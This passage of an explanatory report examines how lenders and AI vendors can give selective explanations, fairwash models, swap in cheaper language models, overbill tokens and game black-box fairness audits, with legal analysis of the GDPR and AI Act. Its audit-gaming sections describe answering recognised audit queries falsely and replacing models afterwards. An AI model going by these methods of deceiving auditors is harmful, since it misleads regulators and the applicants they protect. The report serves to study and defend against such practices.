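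The applicant can't insist that the lender name the smaller change, because which one is smaller depends on the units. Changes of £10,000 and two years are 10 and 2 if money is counted in thousands of pounds, but 1 and 2 if it is counted in tens of thousands. A more careful method divides each change by how much that feature typically varies within a comparison group, but somebody has to choose the group. SHAP also needs a comparison group, since it measures how far the applicant is from the group's average.

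In the table, income typically varies by £20,000, both among all applicants and among tenants in the city. Time at an address varies by eight years among all applicants and by two years among those tenants. The SHAP figures treat income and time at an address as independent.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average time at address | Smaller change | SHAP points for income | SHAP points for address |
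|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £32,000 | 6 years | Two more years at her address | −8 | −80 |
| Tenants in the city | £40,000 | 2.5 years | £10,000 more income | −40 | −10 |

The applicant is a tenant in the city, so the lender can defend comparing her either with everybody who applied or with people in her own situation.

### The argument against post-hoc explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that this problem affects post-hoc explanations in general whenever the two sides have opposed interests. Their argument has three premises:

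1. The party giving the explanation gains if nobody can contest the decision.
2. Many explanations of the same decision are equally defensible.
3. The person receiving one explanation cannot tell which others the giver passed over.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't do what lawmakers want, which is to give people grounds for trusting a decision, contesting it or doing better next time. All of these uses require a true explanation, and a provider whose interests oppose the recipient's has no incentive to give real insight into the model.

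The first premise depends on how long the two sides will deal with each other. People come to trust a human expert by testing her explanations over time, and an expert who wants to keep that trust has a reason to be accurate. Someone who applies for a single loan can't give the lender that reason. A consumer group that collected explanations from thousands of applicants perhaps could, because it would deal with the same lenders for years.

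Bordt and colleagues give two reasons for the second premise. First, a model only has the features in its data, and the real cause of an outcome may not be among them. In their example, smoking caused a patient's disease, but if the records contain age and blood pressure and not smoking, an explanation might name age. Second, even among the available features, a complicated model has no single true reason for its result. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods measure different things, so their answers can differ without any of them being wrong. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model, but they have no standard for deciding which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

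The third premise holds because the applicant sees only one decision and one explanation. To find the alternatives, she would have to run the model on altered versions of her file.

### How much explanations vary

Bordt and colleagues ran standard explanation methods on public datasets and changed one choice at a time. DiCE, in the first row, is a program that generates counterfactuals and can also use them to rank features.

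| What they changed | Data and models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | US census records with 12 features; one model, 87% accurate | For one person, SHAP gave age a large share, while DiCE ranked capital gains first |
| Model | Diabetes records; two models that agreed on 94% of predictions | SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed |
| Model | German credit records; two models, 76% and 74% accurate | For a typical person, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals worked on the other |
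| Model | Breast cancer records; two models with similar error rates | One model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, the other had none |
| Training labels | Breast cancer records; one model trained on true labels (96% accurate), one on random labels (36%) | The SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart |
| Comparison group | Invented data with two groups | Nearly all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other |

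The result with random labels is the most worrying for people who receive explanations, because it means an explanation can look normal even when the model is worthless. Models that agree on nearly every real case can still produce different explanations, partly because many explanation methods run the model on unusual combinations of inputs, where two accurate models may behave quite differently.

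One method can also produce many explanations. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They rely mostly on earlier studies for the effect of settings within a method, such as the weights that LIME gives to altered files.

These experiments don't show how often explanations conflict, because the paper prints explanations for only a few people from each dataset and gives no overall rate of disagreement. When the researchers compared SHAP with LIME on Californian census records, the two methods' explanations were often similar in some respects and different in others. The experiments do show that a lender would have plenty of explanations to choose from, but they can't show that lenders choose in bad faith, since nobody involved had anything to gain from a particular explanation.

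### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could remove much of this freedom by prescribing one method, its settings and its comparison group. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to choose that method, but a regulator could stop lenders from picking whichever method suits them without finding the best one. In the loan example, any fixed comparison group would prevent lenders from picking their own, although the choice of group would still determine whether applicants hear more about income or about addresses.

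Their other, more serious reply is that the trainer still chooses the model, and can do so knowing how the lender will have to explain the results. If two models are equally accurate but one produces explanations that are harder to contest, an outsider would struggle to argue that the trainer should have used the other.

A regulator could also require a counterfactual for every feature that could have changed the decision by itself. The applicant would then see both the income and the address, and the list would stay short enough to read. This wouldn't work for every model, since one of the breast cancer models had no such counterfactuals. Any such rule also needs a check that the lender ran the prescribed method on the model it uses, which a cryptographic proof might provide.

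### Testing explanations for consistency

Researchers have proposed tests of whether an explanation matches the model, whether it stays stable when the applicant's file changes slightly, and whether the features it names were necessary or sufficient for the result. These tests can detect a false explanation but not a selective one, and both letters in the loan example would pass them.

According to Bordt and colleagues, even an examiner who can read the source code and training data can confirm only that the trainer used a recognised method with sensible settings, because there is no correct explanation to compare the result with. They add that anyone with enough access to run consistency tests could test the model's decisions directly, which makes the explanations "useless".

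A test of many decisions can show that a model treats immigrants badly on average, but an applicant can't learn from it why the lender refused her or whether her file contains a mistake. She still needs an explanation of her own case, even if a regulator has no use for it.

### Using models that people can read

Another option is to avoid post-hoc explanations by using a model simple enough to read. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposed interests.

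In the loan example, the formula is as readable as a scoring rule can be, but the lender could still choose between two explanations. That choice stops mattering only when the applicant gets the formula itself, because she can then see both weights, work out every counterfactual and object to whichever feature she likes. A lender that uses a readable model but sends only a short letter keeps most of the advantage it would have with a secret one. Long formulas bring the problem back, because most people would need a summary of a formula with 20 features, and whoever writes the summary chooses what to include.

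The figures that Bordt and colleagues report for their own models suggest that the loss of accuracy, the usual objection to simple models, can be small. On German credit records, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the loan formula does, was 74 per cent accurate, against 76 per cent for a more complicated model. On diabetes records the figures were 71 and 74 per cent. The researchers weren't trying to measure this loss, and two small datasets can't establish how much accuracy a large lender would lose. As with any published rule, this option works best when the lender can verify the features.

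### Explanations that help even when selected

A selected explanation may still be useful to an applicant who only wants the loan. If the lender says that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, and keeps to its rule, she has a target that will work. That may be all she needs, so the argument of Bordt and colleagues is weaker in her case than for an applicant who wants to contest the decision.

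The objection still has some force, because the lender has no particular reason to name the change that is easiest for the applicant. She might find it much easier to stay in her flat for two more years than to raise her income by a third. Meeting the target can also stop being enough if the lender replaces its model before she reapplies. The German credit results suggest this is a risk, since most of the counterfactuals for one model failed on another that was nearly as accurate. An explanation meant to help an applicant improve is much more useful if the lender promises to honour it for a stated period.

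### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means using selected explanations or test results to present an unfair model as fair. The lender in the example would be fairwashing if it knew that its address rule shut out recent immigrants and wrote only about income to make the rule look neutral. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, credits Aïvodji and co-authors (2019) with formally defining the problem as building a stand-in model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations.

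An outsider's chance of detecting this depends on what the firm did. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who reads the code could in principle find some deliberate manipulation. But if a firm merely prefers one accurate model to another, or one accepted method to another, the code contains nothing irregular. An applicant with a single letter has little chance of noticing either practice. This argument concerns what is possible and includes no estimate of how many firms fairwash or how many get caught.

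### Explanations that differ between groups

Popoola and Sheppard are also concerned with a model that gives two groups the same decisions for different reasons. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but the model penalises one of them more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Tests that look only at decisions would miss this. The survey proposes the condition

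P(E ∈ S | x, group a) = P(E ∈ S | x, group b),

where E is the explanation, S is any set of possible explanations and x stands for the features that are relevant to the task. In words, people who are alike in every relevant way should get the same kinds of explanation whatever their group.

Whether a lender meets this condition depends on which features count as relevant. Suppose the lender in the example tells every refused applicant how much more income she needs. If income and time at an address both count as relevant, the lender passes, because immigrants get the same letters as other people with the same income and time at their address. If only income counts, the lender fails, because immigrants have typically spent less time at their address and so need a larger increase than other people on the same income. A lender that chooses the relevant features can therefore choose ones that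 let it pass. According to the survey, fair explanations don't prove that a model is fair.

Some of the survey's claims about earlier work are worth checking before relying on them. It cites Bordt and colleagues for the claim that people can deliberately deceive SHAP and LIME, but their own experiments involved no deception. They found ambiguity in ordinary models with standard methods, and they cite other researchers on deliberate manipulation. The survey also states that Anders and co-authors (2020) proved that no post-hoc method in a broad class can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Bordt and colleagues describe the same paper much more narrowly, as showing that one family of explanations can be manipulated.

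The survey's main conclusion is that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same criteria to all groups. Its reason is that this is a causal question, which can't be answered from observed data without causal assumptions. An auditor who can defend such assumptions may still be able to draw useful conclusions.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an "explanation"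 only in a non-binding recital, and Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR created no general right to one.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union changed this for fully automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected it from telling her more. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the information it had sent her was wrong.

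The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result in her case. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

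That suggestion is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and firms could still choose which ones to give. In the loan example, a letter that mentioned only income would probably fall short, because it wouldn't tell the applicant that the lender had used her address. A letter that named both features but gave a counterfactual only for income would be harder to fault, because the judgment doesn't specify how many variations a firm must describe.

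The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. This weakens the third premise of Bordt and colleagues once a dispute reaches a judge, who may be able to see what the firm passed over even though the applicant still can't.

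An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor and a list of scores covering a full year, so that she could check the answer herself. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposed disclosures.

The case also shows that a self-serving explanation can help the person who receives it, because any explanation commits a firm to a statement that it may later have to defend. What Dun & Bradstreet told CK conflicted with the refusal, which gave the judges something definite to investigate. The Court said that the firm had to explain the conflict if it was real. But more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, the courts were still working out what the firm had to tell her.

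### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

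This right differs from the GDPR right in two ways that matter for lending. It covers decisions that someone takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It also places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, whereas in the Austrian case the duty fell on the firm that computed the score. Under Article 86, a lender may have to explain a model that it licenses and cannot inspect, so its contract should oblige the trainer to supply the information it needs.

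Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should apply to the AI Act too, and that an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to require them to give prompt reasons for refusing a request. These are a campaign group's proposals and are not yet binding.

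It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gives the date as 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most duties attached to them, will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that dates the amendment does not address stay the same.

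Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply. A lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain, and applicants could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring, but neither reading is settled.

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Read literally, the text could let a private lender keep an old model unchanged and owe its applicants no explanation under Article 86. For now, an applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR, provided that a computer made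 the decision alone.

### Questions to ask about an explanation

- Which of my data did you use, and where did you get them? The GDPR entitles people to check the data for errors, and a wrong entry may be the quickest thing to correct.
- What other changes would have led to a different decision? One counterfactual shows one way to get the loan. Asking about each feature separately makes it harder for the lender to leave out an awkward one.
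- Whom did you compare me with? If the explanation says that income mattered most, the answer may depend on the comparison group.
- When did you choose this method of explanation, and do you use it for everyone? A lender that chose its method before it saw the case had less opportunity to pick a convenient answer.
- Did this explanation come from the model that scored me? A lender may have changed its model since the decision, or may be describing a simplified version.
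- If I make the change you suggest, will you approve me, and until what date does that promise hold? Without a date, the applicant bears the whole risk that the lender changes its model.
- Did a person make the final decision, and can someone there reverse it? The answer helps to show whether the GDPR or the AI Act applies, and tells the applicant whom to persuade.
- If part of the answer is a trade secret, have you given it to the data protection authority or the court? In the EU, a firm that relies on secrecy can't keep the information from both.

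## Checking a model bought as a service

A lender can't reliably explain a refusal unless it knows which model produced the decision. Many lenders don't run models themselves. They pay to send each applicant's file to the trainer, or to a reseller that forwards it, and receive an answer. The best evidence on how such services behave comes from large language models, because many firms sell access to the same models and researchers can compare the services. A lender might use a language model to read bank statements or draft refusal letters.

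### A cheaper model than the one sold

Large models cost more to run than small ones, and the customer sees only the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a seller can save money by substituting a smaller model from the same family, a different model, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. A seller may also switch models to cope with heavy demand. Even then, the switch matters to a lender that tested the original model for fairness, because an equally accurate substitute can have a different parity gap.

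Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting a switch from outside.

| Test | Result | How a seller can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It usually named its family, but gave its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time | Instruct the model to give another name |
| Train a classifier to recognise its style | About 50% accurate at telling quantized copies from originals, the same as guessing | No need to |
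| Compare exam scores | On one general test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8% | Send well-known exam questions to the genuine model |
| Compare the spread of answers with the genuine model's | When a quantized copy gave 20% of the answers, the test detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than it accuses an honest seller | Substitute only some answers |
| Compare the probabilities behind each word | The strongest signal, but it requires a copy of the genuine model | Withhold the probabilities |

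Partial substitution is hard to detect because the genuine model still answers most requests. Suppose the genuine model answers 98 per cent of a customer's test questions correctly and the substitute answers 70 per cent. If the substitute handles one request in ten, the service scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 per cent, 2.8 points lower than the genuine model. With 125 questions for each service, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 2.3 points, so the customer couldn't tell whether the provider had used a substitute.

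*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates that about 72 queries are enough to catch a quantized copy of one very small model when the copy supplies a tenth of the answers, but only if the questions allow many different answers. Honest sellers also choose different settings, which can look like substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, tells the two apart because a setting shifts all the answers, while occasional substitution adds a few that look odd for the model sold.

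At best, these tests show that a service behaves differently from the genuine model. They can't show why, and passing them doesn't prove that the seller is honest.

### How resellers behave

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave noticeably less accurate answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. In the worst case, a reseller answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

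The results also changed over time, with seven of 35 reseller-model combinations moving into or out of the suspect group when the researchers retested them 11 to 18 days later. One reseller's shortfall on GPT-6 Astra fell from 18 points to less than 1. A single test before signing a contract is therefore weak evidence of how the service will perform a month later.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the check wrongly failed 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures. Higher prices did not predict better service, and neither did passing the check. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed but answered only about 37 per cent of medical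 questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the official version. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning.

Neither study used a random sample of resellers, and neither shows that trainers cheat customers who buy from them directly. But trainers do change models openly. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), the Chinese trainer DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would answer requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price. A lender that had tested V4 Pro for fairness would have to repeat its tests on V4.1 Flash.

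### What trusted hardware adds

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software and model inside it, and the customer compares this with the fingerprint of the model it bought. Because the fingerprint is computed from the model itself, the check can detect a quantized copy even if its outputs pass every test.

The slowdown from using the sealed area can be small. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed area reduced its output from 971 to 943 tokens (pieces of text) per second, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With one request at a time, the loss was 15 per cent.

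With this hardware, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. A cryptographic proof that the model produced the answer would avoid this, but it would take much more computation. Someone also has to publish a reliable fingerprint of the genuine model, and a reseller could still alter an answer before it reaches the customer unless the trainer signs the answer. The main obstacle is that the seller must agree to use the hardware. Even if the seller agrees, the fingerprint only identifies the model and doesn't show that it is fair.

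### Why payment per token rewards misreporting

Most trainers charge for language models by the token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The same text can break into tokens in several ways. In an example from Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, Dam and ascus, but the trainer could report four: Da, ma, s and cus. The customer gets the same word either way. The trainer's profit is

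price × tokens reported − cost of the tokens actually generated,

so every extra token it reports is pure profit.

Suppose a lender orders 10,000 refusal letters of 2,000 characters each, and tokens average four characters.

| What the trainer reports | Tokens | Bill at £20 per million tokens | Bill at £5 per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true tokens | 5 million | £100 | £100 |
| Every token split in two | 10 million | £200 | £100 |

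Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if the bill is a sum of prices for individual tokens, only pricing by characters removes the provider's reward for misreporting how a text was split into tokens. To remove that reward, every way of splitting the text must cost the same. One way is to split it into single characters, so a token's price must equal the total price of its characters. The lender can count the characters itself, and splitting tokens doesn't change the count.

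To switch from charging per token to charging per character, the trainer multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character, here £20 × 0.25 = £5. Its average profit margin stays the same, but it can lose money on texts with unusually short tokens, and these texts are often not in English. The rule allows different prices for different characters, so a trainer might charge more for some scripts and pass the cost to the people who use them.

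Payment per character doesn't stop a trainer from making answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking services for a longer answer and measuring how much was added. An answer that the seller has already padded grows less. They flagged 7 of 15 services. On models they controlled, the test wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of honest services on average. But they count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, including one meant to improve them.

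Extra charges can also come from input tokens. Five of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five. That reseller had charged for the extra tokens at its listed price, so a customer who compared the bill with the price list would have found nothing wrong.

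### Reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot see

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charged for all of these steps but showed customers only a summary. Customers therefore can't count the hidden text themselves. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that no audit can certify such a bill if the audit's evidence comes from the seller.

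A customer can still test whether paying for more reasoning makes a difference. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that sends a service the same new problem twice in random order, once at the reasoning level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. If the seller secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

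The test measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets on the paid answer, starting at 1 and averaged over all possible stakes. After s wins in a row, the evidence is

(2^(s+1) − 1)/(s + 1).

The test certifies the service once the evidence reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 20 if the seller treats both requests alike. Seven wins give 31.9. Six give only 18.1, yet the paper also reports a few certifications after six pairs.

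The researchers ran 89 audits on seven resellers. Sixty-nine led to certification, but six of the resellers failed for at least one model. In 9 of the 20 failed audits, the reseller seemed to provide too little reasoning. In the other 11, it seemed to provide extra reasoning when the customer had asked for little or none, which raises the bill when the customer pays by the token.

The 5 per cent limit covers only the risk of wrongly certifying a dishonest seller. An honest service can still fail if the two levels of reasoning happen to perform alike. For one model, the difference in accuracy between them ranged from 7 to 26 points on four dates. The test worked for only 20 of 27 models. It did not work for GPT-6 Astra, for example, because the model's low setting did as well as its high one on the test problems.

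### Explanations that reveal the model

The lender wants explanations it can pass on to applicants, but a rival could buy the same service and use the explanations to copy the model. The earlier rule gives 4 points for each £1,000 of income and 20 for each year at an address. A rival could work out the whole formula from one score and an explanation that states how much each feature adds. Without the explanation, it would need three well-chosen scores.

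Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, found that explanations can also make neural networks easier to copy. In their main image-recognition experiments, explanations showing how the output responds to a small change in each input reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows that counterfactuals can also reveal a model. In the loan example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she needed either £40,000 of income or four years at her address. Each option identifies a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. The fuller answer would help her contest the decision, but it would also reveal the rule to anyone who knows that the boundary is a straight line, because two points determine such a line.

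Trainers of language models face the same choice about how much of a model's reasoning to show. Hoque and colleagues give three reasons for hiding it: competitors could train their own models on it, attackers could use it to get past safeguards, and it might contain private information. They report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 gave short summaries of their reasoning, and that Anthropic disclosed part of it. Newer models have since replaced the ones they describe.

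In lending, the conflict is easier to manage because an applicant needs an explanation of only one decision, while a rival usually needs many to copy the model. A trainer can fully explain each real refusal and limit bulk requests based on made-up applications. These limits protect a complicated model much better than they protect a short formula, which a rival could work out from a few explanations.

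### A lender that prefers not to know

The discussion so far has assumed that the customer wants the truth about the model, but the customer may not want to know how fair it is. A lender that finds a large parity gap must either pay to reduce it or keep lending with a record showing that it knew about the gap.

Suppose the model is unfair and correcting it would cost the lender £2 million in profit. A regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the problem. It would fine the lender £5 million if the lender had never tested the model, and £12 million if it had tested the model and done nothing. Not testing therefore costs the lender £1 million in expected fines. If it tests, it loses £2 million by correcting the model or £2.4 million in expected fines by leaving it unchanged, so it does better not to test. If the fine were £12 million in both cases, not testing would cost £2.4 million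 and the lender would do better to test and correct the model.

The trainer may be happy with this arrangement, since a customer that doesn't ask about fairness is easier to sell to. The lender can also prevent the trainer from comparing true-positive rates by withholding its repayment records. Each firm can then say it relied on the other. It is hard to measure how common this is, because firms that avoid testing produce no results.

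### What a contract can require

Cai and colleagues call on sellers to disclose exact model versions, including any quantization, along with word probabilities and possibly hardware attestations. A lender can ask for these in its contract, and for terms that deal with the other conflicts:

- **Changes.** The seller gives notice before it changes the model, its settings or any hidden instructions, and keeps the old version running until the lender has repeated its fairness tests.
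- **Testing.** The lender may send unannounced test cases through its ordinary account. The contract fixes the number of cases, the size of difference that counts as a breach and the date of a retest, because one bad result may be chance.
- **Price.** The lender pays by the character for text it can see. For hidden reasoning, a fixed price per decision removes the reward for overcounting but rewards the seller for reasoning less, so the lender also needs the right to test the level of reasoning.
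- **Explanations.** The trainer supplies what the lender needs to explain each refusal, and the lender agrees not to use it to copy the model.
- **Fairness.** The lender supplies repayment outcomes, the trainer calculates the gaps between groups on fixed dates, and both send the results to an outside auditor.

The lender has its own reasons to enforce the terms on price and substitution. It may not want to enforce the last term, and the two firms can agree to drop it without asking the applicants.

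## Auditing a model whose trainer knows of the audit

An outside auditor can test a model even if neither the trainer nor the lender wants to know the result. But the trainer usually knows the test is coming and may be able to guess which cases the auditor will use. Meta was in this position in Japan in 2024, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz described for Reuters on 31 December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his report.

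Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements, and Meta feared that they would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue. The regulators judged Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually the searches found no scams for four days in a row. Japan did not require verification, and Meta added the tactic to its plans for other countries. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication that carried the Reuters report, quotes a document on keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

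Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platforms. The deleted scams were gone, but the regulators could no longer judge from their searches how many others remained. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches find 500, deleting those 500 removes 5 per cent of the scams, but the regulators see a fall of 100 per cent.

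The regulators were counting scams, but a fairness audit has the same weakness because it also judges many decisions by a few that the trainer may recognise.

### The standard audit and its weak point

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe the usual procedure, which requires no access to the model's code or training data:

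1. The auditor chooses a measure and a tolerance, for example a parity gap of at most 10 percentage points.
2. It gathers an audit set of applicants' files and notes each applicant's group.
3. It sends the files to the trainer, which returns the model's decisions.
4. It calculates the approval rate in each group and the difference between them.
5. The model passes if the difference is within the tolerance.

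Suppose the audit set contains 200 applicants from each group, and the model approves 120 from group A and 90 from group B. The gap is 15 points, so the model fails. Even if everyone is honest, this result is imprecise, because another random sample of the same size could easily have produced a gap 10 points larger or smaller. The gap among all applicants may therefore be within the tolerance.

If the trainer recognises the auditor's cases, it can pass without changing the model that real applicants face. Ten false approvals in group B would bring the measured gap down to 10 points. In general, the smallest number of false answers that can turn a fail into a pass is

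(true gap on the audit set − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit set,

rounded up. Two false answers among 400 are therefore enough to hide 1 point of unfairness when the groups are equal. If the smaller group makes up only a tenth of the audit set, two false answers can hide 5 points. The audit is weakest for minorities, whom it may be most important to protect.

The parity gap is especially vulnerable to manipulation because it counts decisions regardless of whether they were right. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) says that it is the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, and that regulatory practice makes manipulation easier by requiring auditors to announce an audit in advance.

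Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem if all the answers come from the trainer. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) shows that false answers that meet the tolerance can look exactly like the true answers of a fair model. An auditor with no other source of information can only certify the answers it received.

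### Replacing the model after the audit

A trainer can also answer every question truthfully and deploy a different model later. In 2022, Yan and Zhang proposed a stricter standard for this case, called manipulation-proof auditing. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) explain the standard and test its limits in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* Under this standard, the trainer may replace its model, but the new one must give the same answers to the audit questions, because the auditor could ask them again. The auditor also knows which family of models the trainer uses, such as decision trees.

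The standard has two requirements. The gap on the audit set must be close to the gap among all applicants, and

max |gap(h) − gap(h′)| < ε,

where h and h′ are any two models in the family that agree with all the answers so far, and ε is the largest change the auditor will accept. An audit that meets both requirements limits how unfair any later model can be, as long as it stays in the family and matches those answers.

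The difficulty of the audit depends on the family of models that the trainer's model could belong to. If the auditor knows that the model is a single cut-off on a score from 0 to 1,000, they can find the cut-off exactly with about ten well-chosen questions. The trainer then can't move it without contradicting an earlier answer. But if the model could be any rule, the auditor learns nothing about other applicants from the answer for one.

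For such unrestricted models, Godinot and colleagues prove that the largest possible difference between two consistent models is

2 − (share of group A in the audit set + share of group B in the audit set).

The range is at most 2, because the gap can run from −1, where the model approves everyone in group B and no one in group A, to +1, where it does the reverse. Checking a tenth of each group reduces the range to 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group but not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing them can do better than choosing at random.

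The paper extends this argument to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, as many large models can. The extension gives only a minimum for the trainer's remaining freedom, so it doesn't fully rule out a small gain from a cleverer strategy.

The researchers tried about 500 configurations of four kinds of model and audited a tenth of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, which covered census incomes and criminal defendants, simple linear models left the trainer very little freedom. On census incomes and a small set of school pupils, the most flexible tree-based models left the trainer almost the full range of 2. On the defendant data, no model could fit arbitrary answers well, and the effect was much weaker.

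These results add to the case for readable models, because an auditor needs fewer questions to identify a short formula. But the auditor has to know that the trainer uses the simple model it declared. Yan and Zhang's method chooses questions to rule out as many models as possible. It requires training many copies of the model, and they tested it only on linear models and small datasets.

### How far the gap could grow

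Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap can grow after an audit of limited size. Let N be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. These are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other group. If the auditor can check B decisions and the larger group has s_max members, a trainer that can deploy any model can increase the gap by at least

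(N − B)/s_max,

or by zero if B is greater than N.

If group A has 300 approvals out of 500 decisions and group B has 250 out of 500, the gap in approval rates is 0.1. Reversing any of the 200 refusals in A or the 250 approvals in B would widen the gap, so N is 450. An audit of 200 decisions leaves at least 250 of these that the trainer could still reverse. Each reversal widens the gap by 1/500, so it can grow by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6.

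This result assumes that the auditor uses its whole budget on those 450 decisions. A random audit with 100 people from each group would typically cover only 90 of them.

| Decisions checked | Largest later gap in favour of A | Largest later gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
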